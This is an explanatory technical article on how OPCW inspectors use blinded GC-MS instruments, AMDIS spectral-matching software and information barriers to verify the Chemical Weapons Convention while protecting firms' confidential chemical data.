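# Blinded instruments and information barriers in chemical weapons verification

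## Chemical inspections and the rule that instruments must hide irrelevant findings

A blinded instrument shows its user only part of what it measures. It takes a full reading, compares it with an agreed list, and displays only the matches. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, can run one of their main laboratory instruments this way at chemical plants. Nuclear weapons laboratories have developed a stricter device, the information barrier, which measures a secret object and shows the inspector only a conclusion. In both cases, the difficulty is that the inspected party, or host, keeps legitimate secrets in the same place where the inspector has to look for evidence.

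### The Convention and its three schedules

The Convention opened for signature in Paris in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and its members must destroy any chemical weapons and weapons plants they have. They also accept inspections of civilian industry, because a state can make chemical weapons with ordinary commercial equipment and ingredients. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, notes that thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, can be turned into mustard agent in a single step.

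The annex on chemicals in the OPCW's consolidated text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* sorts the chemicals of concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents, such as sarin, VX, the mustards and ricin, and the ingredients used in the last step of making them, all of which have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and precursors, such as thiodiglycol, that industry uses, though not in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that may be bulk industrial products, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide.

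Many entries in the schedules cover a whole family of chemicals. One entry in Schedule 2 includes almost any chemical with a phosphorus atom bonded to one methyl, ethyl or propyl group and to no other carbon, so the list covers far more compounds than its length suggests. The schedules set out what inspectors routinely check, but they do not define what a chemical weapon is. The ban applies to any toxic chemical made for a prohibited purpose, so a newly invented nerve agent could be illegal without being listed.

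### A routine inspection

Each member state declares the plants that make or handle scheduled chemicals above set amounts, and the OPCW sends inspectors to check the declarations. The OPCW also inspects plants that make large quantities of other organic chemicals, because their equipment might be able to make scheduled ones. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK government's guide for firms that expect a visit, sets out the treaty's thresholds and time limits.

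| Type of site | What opens it to inspection | Minimum notice | Normal limit on stay | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any declared production facility | 24 hours | None | Systematic verification, with on-site instruments |
| Schedule 2 | More than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours | "Shall" |
| Schedule 3 | More than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours | "May" |
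| Other chemical production | More than 200 tonnes a year of unscheduled organic chemicals | 120 hours | 24 hours | "May" |

A team usually has two to four inspectors, or up to six if it plans to take samples. The firm briefs the inspectors and shows them round the plant. The inspectors then check whether the quantities in the production, purchase and sales records balance. If they want a sample, plant staff draw it while the inspectors watch. The host may keep a portion and may be present at the analysis. Before the team leaves, the firm sees a draft of the inspection report and can object to sensitive business information in it.

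According to an OPCW leaflet, its inspectors also use sampling in investigations of alleged use and in challenge inspections. In a challenge inspection, one member state demands a visit to any site in another, declared or not, at very short notice. The UK government reports that no state has yet asked for one. Almost all practical experience with sampling in industry therefore comes from routine visits.

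### The question a sample has to answer

Part VII, paragraph 27 of the treaty's Verification Annex makes sampling and analysis compulsory at Schedule 2 sites "to check for the absence of undeclared scheduled chemicals". The corresponding paragraphs for Schedule 3 sites and other chemical plants, in Parts VIII and IX, use "may" instead of "shall". The Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, relied on the word "shall" in the OPCW's *Report on Schedule 2 Sampling and Analysis Start-Up Period* (2008) to argue that giving up sampling at Schedule 2 sites was not an option. Yet sampling there did not begin until September 2006, more than nine years after the treaty came into force, with a trial of 13 inspections in 13 countries.

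Sampling is useful because it is the only direct way to determine what a reactor contains. An inspector cannot tell by looking, and production records give no absolute assurance. A sample gives better evidence, but only about one vessel at one moment. The OPCW planned to take one to three samples per inspection for the time being, and conceded that it would have to take more for the method to be credible in the long term.

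At the time of the trial, inspectors checked only whether a chemical was present, not how much of it there was. They did not need to know what else was in the flask, who would buy the product or how the firm had made it.

An instrument cannot test only for the chemicals on the list. The standard tool, the gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer (GC-MS), separates a mixture and records a pattern of molecular fragments for each component it detects. Software then compares those patterns with a reference library. To establish that sarin is absent, the instrument has to analyze what is present, so it also produces a partial inventory of the firm's chemicals.

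### What firms stood to lose

The Office of Technology Assessment warned that residue from a valve or seal on a production line could disclose proprietary information about other products the firm makes on the same equipment. If one of those products is not yet on the market, the residue gives a competitor early information about it.

Impurities can also reveal confidential information. The side products of a reaction depend on the starting materials and the conditions, so a chemist who sees them can make a fair guess at the process route. On several inspections in the OPCW's trial, the instrument found low-level impurities that matched the reference library, and the team could explain them because it already knew the process chemistry. A competitor would instead work back from the impurities to the process. Catalysts, temperatures, pressures and reaction times are among the details that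 firms guard most closely, and a trace of catalyst or a revealing by-product can end up in a sample.

The plants most worth sampling may also have the most commercial secrets to protect. For its trial, the OPCW chose only plants with batch or multipurpose equipment because it reasoned that flexible equipment is more likely to be capable of making undeclared scheduled chemicals. But such equipment can also contain residues of several commercial products.

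In the early 1990s, the US chemical industry's main worry about on-site inspections was losing trade secrets. Much of its know-how was unpatented, partly because patents require publication, so only secrecy protected it. Inspection teams would include nationals of competitor countries. The Office of Technology Assessment cited a 1992 survey of industrial espionage in which 8 of 11 chemical companies reported attempts to take proprietary information. Six of the incidents had cost a total of $86.25 million. The sample was tiny, and the Office acknowledged that victims were more likely to reply.

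A better test was a trial inspection at a Monsanto agricultural-chemicals plant in Louisiana, where a company engineer who did not know the plant played the spy. The engineer looked round, read records, and deduced enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money. This may have been a worst case, since the engineer had two and a half days solely for spying and was supervised less closely than the rest of the team. No blinded instrument would have prevented it, because the information came from visible equipment and written records. The Office judged overall that inspections would add only marginally to the espionage that firms already faced, since bribing an employee would almost certainly be easier than planting an inspector.

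Firms still had a reason to prefer prevention to punishment. Under the treaty's Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW is not liable when its staff breach confidentiality. Its Director-General can discipline inspectors and, in serious cases, lift their immunity. But a firm might learn of a theft only months later, when a foreign rival sold a cheaper version of its product, and tracing the theft to one member of a multinational team would be extremely hard. If the instrument never showed inspectors the data, no one would need to establish whether they had leaked it.

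It was also legally attractive in the United States, where the Constitution restricts searches without a warrant. Police may have a trained dog sniff a suspicious package without one, because the dog's reaction reveals only whether contraband is present. The Office of Technology Assessment reasoned that a sufficiently selective instrument might be allowed without a warrant for the same reason, and it described "blinded" instruments whose software would report only treaty-controlled chemicals.

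### From a duty on inspectors to a requirement on machines

Under the treaty's general rule on secrecy, paragraph 13 of the Confidentiality Annex, a host may take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect confidentiality, provided that it still fulfils its obligation to demonstrate compliance. A firm may shroud a control panel or log off a computer, but it cannot use secrecy to refuse sampling altogether, and the UK government warns firms that routine concealment will make inspectors suspicious. These rules are in annexes, which bind member states as firmly as the main articles do, as the US government notes in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

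Inspectors may request only the information they need for their mandate, and under paragraph 8 of the same annex they may not record anything they come across incidentally that has no bearing on compliance. Inspectors can follow that rule by not writing such information down, but a mass spectrometer records whatever reaches its detector unless someone has designed the system to discard or conceal it. Equipment specifications therefore had to incorporate the rule.

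The host must let inspectors bring approved instruments on to the site. The OPCW keeps the instruments in its own custody, calibrates them and protects them against unauthorised alteration. In return, the host may examine each item at the point of entry, normally an airport, and exclude any that does not meet the approved description.

The member states first adopted that description in May 1997, as decision C-I/DEC.71, and revised it in 2010. Annex 2, paragraph 1.2 of the OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010) contains the minimum characteristics of analytical equipment. Those that bear on secrecy amount to a specification for a blinded instrument:

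- The technique must allow a definition of the chemicals that are relevant to the inspection.
- It must allow the instrument to identify and record those chemicals while suppressing both "the indication and recording" of everything unrelated.
- It must be possible to convert the result to the presence or absence of scheduled chemicals, as far as the capability and reliability of the hardware and software permit.
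- The host must be able to verify the suppression and the conversion at the point of entry.
- Where applicable, it must be possible to remove detachable parts that could retain chemicals or information from the site.

The rule covers both "indication" and "recording", so an instrument may not show an empty screen while keeping the raw data on a disk. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment had described a worse possibility, a covert memory chip that would store the full analysis for someone to read later. Removing detachable parts deals with the disk but does little about a hidden chip, which a check at an airport might well miss. Annex 1 gives the host state some further protection. The state's authorities should have access to each item well before its use on their territory, and they may refuse any item that the OPCW has withheld from them.

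The same paragraph calls for high sensitivity and "a minimum of false indications". That is harder to achieve when the data are hidden, because an analyst who cannot see the underlying spectrum has less evidence for judging a doubtful match. The decision requires instruments that can hide data, but inspectors do not have to use that feature every time. A host can therefore choose between blinded mode, in which the instrument shows only matches with the OPCW's library, and open mode, in which inspectors see the full data.

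### The information barrier

Nuclear inspectors face a harder version of the problem, because the measurement itself may be a state secret. *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* (MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues, 1998), a paper from the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, defines an information barrier as the hardware, software and procedures that separate a classified data-collection system from an unclassified display. Such a barrier has three parts: a measurement of the sensitive object, hidden processing, and an output both sides agreed on in advance. In a blinded GC-MS, the spectrometer makes the measurement, the library comparison is the hidden processing, and the output is a list of any scheduled chemicals found.

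The Los Alamos team treated every connection across the barrier as a possible leak, so its design is stricter. The team wanted filters on the power supply, shielding against radio emissions and controls on who could bring a radiation detector into the room. Even the circuit for error messages needed protection, because a signal path into the classified side can also carry information out.

An information barrier has to satisfy both the host and the inspector. The host needs assurance that the instrument will not leak secrets, which is called certification, and the inspector needs assurance that its results are genuine, which is called authentication. Measures that help with one can hurt the other. A host would prefer a sealed box that shows only a green or red light, but an inspector would not know whether the box had computed the answer or someone had wired the green light to stay on. MacArthur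 and colleagues wanted both sides to review the software and test the whole system on unclassified sources beforehand, because the detector and the analysis cannot be inspected once a classified object is inside.

At a chemical plant, the OPCW owns and calibrates the GC-MS, so its inspectors have fewer reasons to doubt the results. The host has a harder task, because it has only a demonstration and a short check of the OPCW's machine to satisfy itself that the rest of the data stays hidden.

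## How the instrument separates and identifies chemicals

Several people handle a sample from a chemical plant, and usually treat it with a solvent, before it reaches the GC-MS. Each stage limits what the instrument can detect, because chemicals left behind in the solvent or on the glassware never reach the detector.

### From the reactor to the vial

*Chemical Weapons Convention: Sampling and Analysis* (US Department of Commerce, 2006) sets out the procedure for American plants. Government escorts first negotiate with the inspectors over the method of analysis and which scheduled chemicals the team will test for. Plant staff then draw the sample, normally at a point named in the firm's inspection agreement or already used for sampling. The escorts will usually propose that the firm also analyze its own material from the same point as soon as possible. The firm then knows about any awkward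 result in advance and can compare its own finding with the inspectors'.

The samples are small, usually 5 ml for an ordinary organic liquid, 10 g for a bulk solid and 250 ml for water, according to an OPCW leaflet. The inspectors divide the sample into eight portions. The host keeps one, and two are used for on-site analysis. According to the leaflet, the other five are all reserved for laboratories elsewhere, but the US bulletin has only four set aside for them, with the fifth in the joint custody of the inspectors and their escorts. Joint custody would matter in a dispute because neither side could tamper with that portion alone.

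Samples go to outside laboratories only when the on-site result remains ambiguous. At least two OPCW-designated laboratories must then test them. US law forbids sending samples from American plants abroad, but in 2006 the United States had two designated laboratories of its own.

Few process samples can go straight into the instrument, so inspectors usually extract the chemicals of interest with dichloromethane, water or a mixture of triethylamine and methanol. Some compounds do not vaporise cleanly and need a further step. For example, chemists convert methylphosphonic acid, which forms when several nerve agents break down, into a more volatile silicon-containing derivative. Lewisite, an arsenic-based blister agent, needs a separate procedure. *Identification of chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015), an article on the OPCW's mobile laboratory, reports that the standard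 preparation covers the target chemicals fairly well. However, it requires bulky equipment and a lot of manual work and solvent, and only a few samples can be prepared in a day.

Before analyzing the sample, the inspectors run a test mixture of known compounds to calibrate the instrument and check its performance. They then run pure solvent and a blank sample to check for contamination left from earlier work. At the end of the day, they run the test mixture again to detect any fault that has developed since the first run.

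### Inside the GC-MS

*Identifying Chemical Warfare Agents Through Analytical Chemistry* (García López, 2025) describes the instrument as two machines in series. In the gas chromatograph, a heated inlet vaporises the sample and a stream of gas carries the vapour into a long, thin column with a chemical coating on its inner wall. Some molecules cling to the coating more than others, so the components of the mixture leave the column at different times.

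As each component arrives, the mass spectrometer then hits it with high-energy electrons, which break its molecules into charged fragments. An analyzer sorts the fragments by their ratio of mass to charge, written m/z, and a detector records how many there are at each ratio. Most fragments carry a single charge, so their m/z equals their mass. The pattern of fragments is the compound's mass spectrum.

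The spectrometer repeats this sweep, or scan, about once a second for perhaps half an hour. This produces a table with one row for each scan and one column for each m/z value. A single column plotted against time is an ion chromatogram, which shows when fragments of that mass arrived. The sum of all the columns is the total ion chromatogram, which has a peak for each major component.

Compounds in a real process sample overlap as they leave the column, so one peak may contain several of them. The column's coating also slowly bleeds into the gas stream, and residues in the spectrometer add fragments of their own. A spectrum read straight from the table is therefore often a blend, which may match nothing in the library or match the wrong compound.

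According to the Commerce Department's bulletin, the OPCW's portable instrument can detect scheduled chemicals at concentrations as low as about 1 to 10 parts per million. At that level, a scheduled chemical may appear as a faint bump on the side of a much larger peak.

### Why software took over from the analyst

Analysts traditionally deal with overlaps by eye. They choose a quiet stretch near the peak, subtract it as background, search the library with what remains and judge whether the best match is convincing. This takes hours for a complex sample and requires the analyst to look at the whole record. At an inspected plant, that record is the partial inventory of the firm's chemicals that the host wants to keep private.

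The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote AMDIS, the Automated Mass Spectral Deconvolution and Identification System. Mallard, Stein and Toropov explain in *AMDIS* that NIST designed the program to work without analyst input to protect sensitive business information in a process stream. The US Defense Department supported the work for use in verifying the Convention, according to NIST's *AMDIS* web page.

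Automation also increased the amount of information to hide. Mallard and colleagues ran AMDIS on a sample of cardamom oil containing traces of pesticide. The program extracted 341 distinct components, including a little caffeine that no one had been looking for. The software that normally comes with such instruments might have found 50. Such a thorough program lists more of a firm's chemicals than most analysts would, so the host's protection depends on the settings that suppress everything except library matches.

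The method comes from Stein's *An Integrated Method for Spectrum Extraction and Compound Identification from GC/MS Data* (1999). Stein aimed to match the performance of a chemist with no prior knowledge of what was in the sample. The program has to measure the noise in the data, find the separate components, extract a clean spectrum for each, and compare the spectra with the library.

### Separating signal from noise

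A detector that counts ions gives a slightly unsteady reading even when the amount of chemical is constant. The typical fluctuation grows with the square root of the signal, and Stein's noise factor is the constant that links the two:

N_f = average random deviation / √signal

AMDIS estimates this constant separately for each data file. It cuts each ion chromatogram into segments of 13 scans and discards any segment that contains a zero. Of the rest, it keeps only segments in which the signal crosses its own average at least seven times, because random noise crosses the average many times while a real chemical peak rises and falls once. For each segment it keeps, it divides the median deviation from the average by the square root of the average. The median of these values is the file's noise factor. Stein found values between 0.5 and 10 on well-tuned instruments.

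AMDIS then uses the noise factor, N_f, to set a minimum height for peaks. For a signal A, one noise unit is N_f × √A, and AMDIS rejects any peak that rises less than four noise units above its baseline. For example, if the noise factor is 1 and a peak reaches a maximum signal of 100, one noise unit is 1 × √100 = 10, so the peak must rise at least 40 above its baseline. If the baseline is at 70, the peak rises only 30 and AMDIS rejects it.

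At a maximum signal of 10,000, the same rule requires a height of 400, which is 4% of the signal instead of 40%. Faint peaks therefore have to stand out much more, in proportion to the signal, than strong ones. The rule excludes many false components, but also some real ones near the limit of detection.

### Finding the components

The fragments of a compound all appear as it leaves the column, so their ion chromatograms should peak at the same time. AMDIS detects a component by finding a group of ions that peak together.

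The timing has to be precise. Many spectrometers take so long to sweep through the masses that a compound's concentration changes noticeably between the start of a scan and its end, and AMDIS first corrects for this skew. It then fits a parabola through the highest reading of each ion and the readings on either side, which places the true maximum within a fraction of a scan. It also calculates how steeply the signal falls away from that maximum:

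sharpness = (A_max − A_n) / (n × N_f × √A_max)

Here A_max is the highest reading and A_n is the reading n scans away from it. AMDIS takes the steepest value on each side, averages the two, and adds the result to a bin one-tenth of a scan wide. When many ions peak sharply together, the bin's total is higher than those around it, and AMDIS records a component at that time.

In one of Stein's tests, three chlorinated solvents and related compounds, each less than one scan from the next, appeared as a single smooth peak in the total ion chromatogram. AMDIS separated and identified all three, with match factors of 91, 87 and 97 out of 100. It could not have done this without the correction for skew.

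If two compounds peak at exactly the same moment, however, AMDIS reports one component with a mixed spectrum, even if the peaks have different shapes. It can also miss a very broad component. Stein acknowledged both faults and the more general problem that the program must decide whether a component exists even when the data may be inconclusive.

### Extracting a clean spectrum

For each component, AMDIS builds a model peak, M(n), which describes how the component's signal rises and falls from scan to scan. The idea goes back to *Extraction of Mass Spectra Free of Background and Neighboring Component Contributions* (Dromey, Stefik and colleagues, 1976), which used the shape of the largest ion chromatogram as the model. Stein added together the signals of all the ions whose sharpness was close to the maximum, which gives a better shape for weak components that have no dominant fragment.

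The program then takes the ion chromatograms one at a time and finds how much of each has the model's shape. It fits this equation by least squares, meaning that it chooses the constants that make the total squared error as small as possible:

A(n) = a + bn + cM(n)

A(n) is the measured signal at scan n. The terms a and bn describe a straight baseline that may slope, and c is the amount of the model peak in the signal. For the clean spectrum, the program calculates the abundance as c times the height of the model peak and leaves out the baseline.

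In an invented example, the model peak has the values 2, 6, 10, 6 and 2 over five scans, and one ion gives readings of 25, 34, 43, 36 and 29. The equation fits exactly with a = 20, b = 1 and c = 2. The ion's abundance is therefore 2 × 10 = 20, although its highest reading was 43. The other 23 units came from a slowly rising background from something else.

When another compound overlaps closely, AMDIS adds a term for its model peak so that its signal can be subtracted, for up to two neighbours. But an irregular column may split one compound into two peaks, and subtracting one from the other would then erase genuine fragments. AMDIS therefore always produces a second spectrum without the subtraction. Stein accepted that the extra spectra increase the chance of a false match, because the alternative was to risk having no good spectrum of the compound.

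After the fit, AMDIS flags a strong fragment ion as doubtful if more than 20% of its signal departs from the model shape, and drops it if more than 60% does. A flagged ion counts only if the library spectrum also contains it, and AMDIS then reduces its weight by 10%.

### Scoring the match

AMDIS compares each clean spectrum with each spectrum in the library and calculates a match factor from 0 to 100. The core of Stein's formula is

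match factor = 100 × [Σ w m √(A_u A_r)]² / (Σ m A_u × Σ m A_r)

where m is the m/z value of a fragment, A_u is its abundance in the unknown spectrum and A_r its abundance in the reference spectrum. The weight w is 1, or 0.9 for a flagged fragment. If the two spectra have identical proportions and no flags, the score is 100, and if they share no fragments it is 0.

This treats the two spectra as arrows in a space with one dimension for each m/z value and squares the cosine of the angle between them. Some other programs leave out the square. *Dereplication of Natural Products Using GC-TOF Mass Spectrometry*, for example, gives the unsquared expression. Squaring affects how strict a threshold is, since a score of 80 on Stein's scale corresponds to a cosine of about 0.89.

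Multiplying by m gives heavy fragments more influence, and taking the square root of the abundances reduces the influence of the most abundant ones. *Expert Algorithm for Substance Identification Using Mass Spectrometry* (2023) explains that this helps because the most abundant fragments are often less distinctive than the rarer ones, and the heavy fragments include the intact molecule.

AMDIS calculates the score in two ways. The "pure" version counts every fragment in the unknown spectrum, so any fragment that the library entry lacks lowers the score. The "impure" version leaves those fragments out, on the assumption that they come from contamination. The final score is 70% of the pure value plus 30% of the impure one. Using the impure version alone could produce false matches for compounds with simple spectra, because their few fragments can appear by chance in the spectrum of something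 else.

The table gives two invented spectra, scaled so that the largest fragment in each is 100. The sample contains a fragment at m/z 80 that the library entry lacks.

| m/z | Library, A_r | Sample, A_u | m × A_r | m × A_u | m × √(A_u A_r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 80 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 100 | 64 | 36 | 6,400 | 3,600 | 4,800 |
| 150 | 25 | 25 | 3,750 | 3,750 | 3,750 |
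| Total | | | 15,150 | 16,350 | 13,550 |

The pure score is 100 × 13,550² / (15,150 × 16,350), or 74.1. Without the stray fragment, the sample's total falls from 16,350 to 12,350 and the impure score is 98.1. The combined score is 0.7 × 74.1 + 0.3 × 98.1 = 81.3.

Stein then applied several corrections. One reduces the score of spectra with very few fragments, which usually come from signals barely above the detection limit. For four fragments the multiplier is 0.97, which lowers this example's score to 78.9. Other corrections allow for closely overlapping neighbours, for spectra with a single dominant fragment, and for fragments too faint for the detector to have recorded.

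### The threshold and the retention index

In the invented example, the penalty for having only four fragments would decide whether AMDIS identified the compound at an inspection. According to the Commerce Department's bulletin, AMDIS counts a compound as identified if its match factor is above 80, so a score of 81.3 would appear in the results and a score of 78.9 would not. D'Arcy and Mallard (2004) explain in *AMDIS — User Guide* that the user chooses this threshold.

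Stein's experience supports 80 as a reasonable threshold. In results for common pollutants, matches above 80 looked reliable, those in the 70s were often correct, and those in the 60s were very uncertain. But the bulletin gives the threshold as "80%", which could be misread as the probability that the identification is right. A match factor measures how similar two spectra are.

That probability varies by compound. One of Stein's reference chemicals, a labelled form of anthracene, has such an unusual spectrum that most matches were probably correct even with scores in the 60s, whereas most matches in that range were probably wrong for a similarly labelled form of toluene. Signal strength also matters. A strong signal with a mediocre score generally comes from a related but different compound, while a weak signal may score poorly because some of its fragments are too faint to distinguish from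 the noise.

Retention time provides a separate check, since two compounds with similar spectra may leave the column at different times. The raw time depends on the column and its temperature, so chemists convert it into a retention index. They use straight-chain hydrocarbons as reference points and assign each one an index of 100 times its number of carbon atoms. The OPCW's test mixture contains those with an even number of carbon atoms, from octane (8) to tetracosane (24).

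Suppose decane (index 1,000) emerges after 6 minutes and dodecane (index 1,200) after 8. A compound that emerges after 6.5 minutes is a quarter of the way between them, so its index is 1,050. If the suspected agent's index in the library is 1,300, the match is almost certainly false, even if the spectrum looks good.

Mallard (2008), in *Possible False Positive Identifications in Gas Chromatography/Mass Spectrometry (GC/MS) Analysis*, tested how much checking retention indices would help by comparing the OPCW's spectra with NIST's general library. Most of the potential confusions with Schedule 1 chemicals involved the family that includes sarin and soman. Retention indices would have eliminated all the confusions in that family, even if the indices had been estimated rather than measured. Confusions were less likely for the family that includes VX, but there were too few retention data to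 rule them all out. AMDIS can run with or without retention indices, so the benefit depends on how the inspectors configure it and on whether the library holds an index for the compound.

### Stein's tests

Stein's own tests used spectra alone. To look for false matches, Stein assembled 43,006 GC-MS data files, mostly from environmental analyses that followed US Environmental Protection Agency procedures. About half of the files came from waste water samples. None of the samples should have contained chemical weapons, so any match with an agent was presumably false. The table shows how many matches AMDIS produced at each level.

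| Compound | 60–69 | 70–79 | 80–89 | 90–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabun | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VX | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soman | 96 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mustard | 111 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarin | 181 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Methylphosphonic acid (as derivative) | 244 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| Pinacolyl alcohol | 5,513 | 2,776 | 141 | 2 |

None of the 43,006 files matched any of the five best-known agents at 80 or above. Taken at face value, this puts the rate of false matches for each agent below about 1 in 14,000 files, with 95% confidence. A threshold of 70 would have produced 63 false reports of sarin.

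Pinacolyl alcohol, an ingredient of soman, did much worse, with 143 matches at 80 or above. Its spectrum resembles those of about a dozen common alcohols. But Stein concluded from the data files that the samples with matches above 85 probably did contain the chemical.

The zeros are somewhat weaker evidence than they look. Stein examined the files behind every score above 80, asked whether a human evaluator would have accepted the match, and used the failures to adjust the formula and its settings. The final test therefore used the same files as the tuning. Waste water is also much less likely to contain close chemical relatives of nerve agents than a reactor that makes organophosphorus pesticides.

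To check for missed chemicals, Stein used three types of contaminated soil containing 10 parts per million of added agents or their breakdown products. At the threshold of 80, AMDIS made 45 identifications, while an analyst using conventional manual background subtraction and a library search made 34. Stein says 80 identifications were possible, but the published table lists only 60, and the counts of 45 and 34 agree with that table. AMDIS made 56% of the possible identifications if there were 80, or 75% if there were 60.

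AMDIS had little trouble with the agents themselves in almost all of the soil contaminated with petroleum or mixed hydrocarbons. A soil full of pesticides and phosphates was harder, and the analyst identified none of its four agents in any of three runs. AMDIS found seven of the 12 possible matches, including sarin whose signal was less than 0.1% of the total and lay beneath a very large peak of trimethyl phosphate. But only two of the seven scored 80 or more. Sarin scored 89, 67 and 88 in three preparations of the same soil, so an inspector who ran only the second would have seen only a match below 80.

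Stein concluded that AMDIS made errors at about the same rate as an analyst. The soil results support that, and in the dirtiest samples AMDIS was clearly better. They also show that finding nothing in a difficult sample is only weak evidence that nothing is there. The OPCW accepted the program for automated identification. On a personal computer of the late 1990s, it took between ten seconds and five minutes to process a half-hour run.

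### What newer software has changed

Laboratories still use AMDIS for ordinary work. *Dual biotic stressors shape volatile organic compound emission patterns* (2026), a study of the chemicals that fruit trees release, used it with a minimum match factor of 80 and required the retention index to be within 5% of the reference value.

Later programs have mostly improved individual steps. By 2004 the instrument maker Agilent had combined AMDIS with its own system for keeping retention times constant, which let users identify pesticides at lower concentrations than with Agilent's system alone. In *Compound identification in GC-MS by simultaneously evaluating mass spectrum and retention index*, Wei, Koo and colleagues combined the mass spectrum and retention index into one score, so that a close match in retention index can support a middling match in spectrum. In *Gas chromatography*, Johnsen,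 Skou and colleagues (2017) introduced PARADISe, which analyzes many samples together and does not need a model peak. Stein had considered methods of this general type in the 1990s and found that no one had fully implemented and tested them for general use.

These advances have not removed the basic limits. *Evaluation of a Simplified Method for GC/MS Qualitative Analysis* (2020) tested PARADISe on a standard mixture of pesticides and industrial pollutants. PARADISe identified every compound at 2 micrograms per millilitre but missed many at lower concentrations. AMDIS and a commercial program performed similarly. None of the programs could distinguish certain isomers, compounds with the same atoms arranged differently. The study counted a match with any compound of the right formula as a success. An inspector could not always accept such a match, because the schedules may list one compound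 but not a closely related one.

Better formulas have not turned the match factor into a probability. *Expert Algorithm for Substance Identification Using Mass Spectrometry* cites work that tuned the weights for mass and abundance and ranked the correct compound first in about 83% of searches. That figure is an average over a whole library, and the best weights change when the library changes. The score for any single compound still has no error rate, which the paper describes as a serious weakness when a laboratory has to defend an identification in court.

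## Blinded and open operating modes

Inspectors use the same GC-MS in both modes, but the software shows them only library matches in blinded mode and the full data in open mode. Stefan Mogl of the OPCW described both modes in a chapter of Mesilaakso's *Chemical Weapons Convention Chemicals Analysis* (2005), a handbook on the treaty's laboratory methods.

### What the inspector sees

Two pieces of software produce the blinding, and a team can use either or both. One is a modification to the program that runs the instrument. The other is a "negotiation module" in AMDIS. The team uses this module during set-up to install the library and choose a security level. The stricter the level, the less AMDIS discloses after processing the data.

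The library is an extract from the OPCW Central Analytical Database (OCAD), a collection of reference spectra and retention indices that OPCW member states have approved. The extract covers only chemicals relevant to the Convention, so AMDIS cannot use it to identify a firm's other chemicals.

| | Blinded mode | Open mode |
|---|---|---|
| Library | An extract from OCAD | OCAD, plus commercial libraries if the host agrees |
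| Chromatogram | Hidden | Visible |
| Peaks that match nothing in OCAD | Hidden | Visible, with their spectra |
| Result on the screen | Any matches with OCAD | Any matches with OCAD, and whatever else the chemist can identify |
| Inspection report | Findings relevant to compliance | Findings relevant to compliance |
| Data on the hard disk | The whole run | The whole run |

Suppose a sample contains 40 compounds, including a scheduled chemical and an unscheduled by-product with a similar spectrum. In blinded mode, the chemist sees two matches and learns nothing about the other 38 compounds. In open mode, the chemist can look up the by-product in a commercial library, which may contain a much better match. That would settle the doubt, but the chemist would also see the whole chromatogram, including the rest of the firm's mixture.

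In 2009 the OPCW updated the software to show only matches within the limits for both match factor and retention index (OPCW, *New Features in Sampling and Analysis During Schedule 2 Inspections*, 2009). This removes many false positives, but it also removes genuine matches that score badly. In one of Stein's soil tests, for example, sarin scored 67, which would have been below a limit of 80. A chemist in blinded mode would have seen nothing, whereas a chemist in open mode could still have examined the peak.

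The remaining limits in open mode are legal. According to the Commerce Department's bulletin, American regulations restrict the analysis to checking for undeclared scheduled chemicals unless the parties agree otherwise after consulting the firm. But a trained chemist can often identify a compound from its spectrum, even without a library, and the regulations can't undo what the chemist has learned. Most hosts in the OPCW's trial accepted open mode anyway. The Secretariat had argued that it gave inspectors extra tools for resolving ambiguous matches, which is in the host's interest too.

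### Why the whole sample is still on the disk

The detailed requirements for the GC-MS are in Appendix 3 of the OPCW's list of approved equipment, decision C-I/DEC.71. The instrument must work with the OPCW's "dual-mode software for blinding", with AMDIS and with spectra from OCAD. Its software must also let the Secretariat adjust, for each inspection, the form of the result, the reference library, the sensitivity and the range of masses it measures.

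The first two settings produce the blinding described above. The other two act earlier, by changing what the instrument records. The hardware must be able to measure masses from 10 to 500 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), but software sets the range for a particular inspection. The instrument doesn't record fragments outside that range, so nobody can recover them later. Narrowing the range also weakens the inspectors' evidence, because AMDIS has fewer fragments to compare and gives the heavy ones the most weight in its score. Lowering the sensitivity would hide some of the faint by-products that reveal how a firm makes its product, but it would also hide faint traces of a nerve agent.

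Blinding alone hides the raw data without deleting them. A literal reading of the rule against recording unrelated information would prohibit even a hidden file of raw data. But AMDIS needs such a file, because it can identify the irrelevant data only after processing the whole run. The Commerce Department's bulletin includes a diagram in which the data go from the GC-MS into the computer's storage, and only then to AMDIS.

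Appendix 3 deals with this mainly through custody. The Secretariat and the host must be able to keep all data in non-volatile memory (which retains data without power) at the inspected site under their joint custody. The hardware and software that acquire, store and compare data must be separable from those that control the instrument. A portable computer with a detachable hard disk does the analysis, and the specification forbids any hidden data storage.

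In blinded mode, the disk still holds a partial inventory of the firm's chemicals, which the inspector may not view. Anyone who copied the raw file and opened it with ordinary software would learn as much as an inspector in open mode. The software protects the firm from a curious operator, but protection from a copied or stolen file depends on who controls the disk.

### Custody from arrival to departure

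Hosts can begin their checks before an inspection. During the trial, officials from member states made 11 day-long visits to the OPCW Laboratory, where they saw a full demonstration of the GC-MS. The laboratory also tests each instrument before dispatch, and Mogl reported that the OPCW's internal oversight office then certifies its performance. This testing and certification show the host that the instrument works properly, but not that it protects confidential information.

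To protect secrecy, the equipment list requires the Secretariat to certify the software for each inspection. But the Secretariat also employs the inspectors, so a cautious host will want its own check. The specification allows for this by requiring hardware and software that the host can easily compare with the verified original package. A match shows that nobody has changed the program since the Secretariat approved it, but would not reveal a flaw or a concealed function in the approved version.

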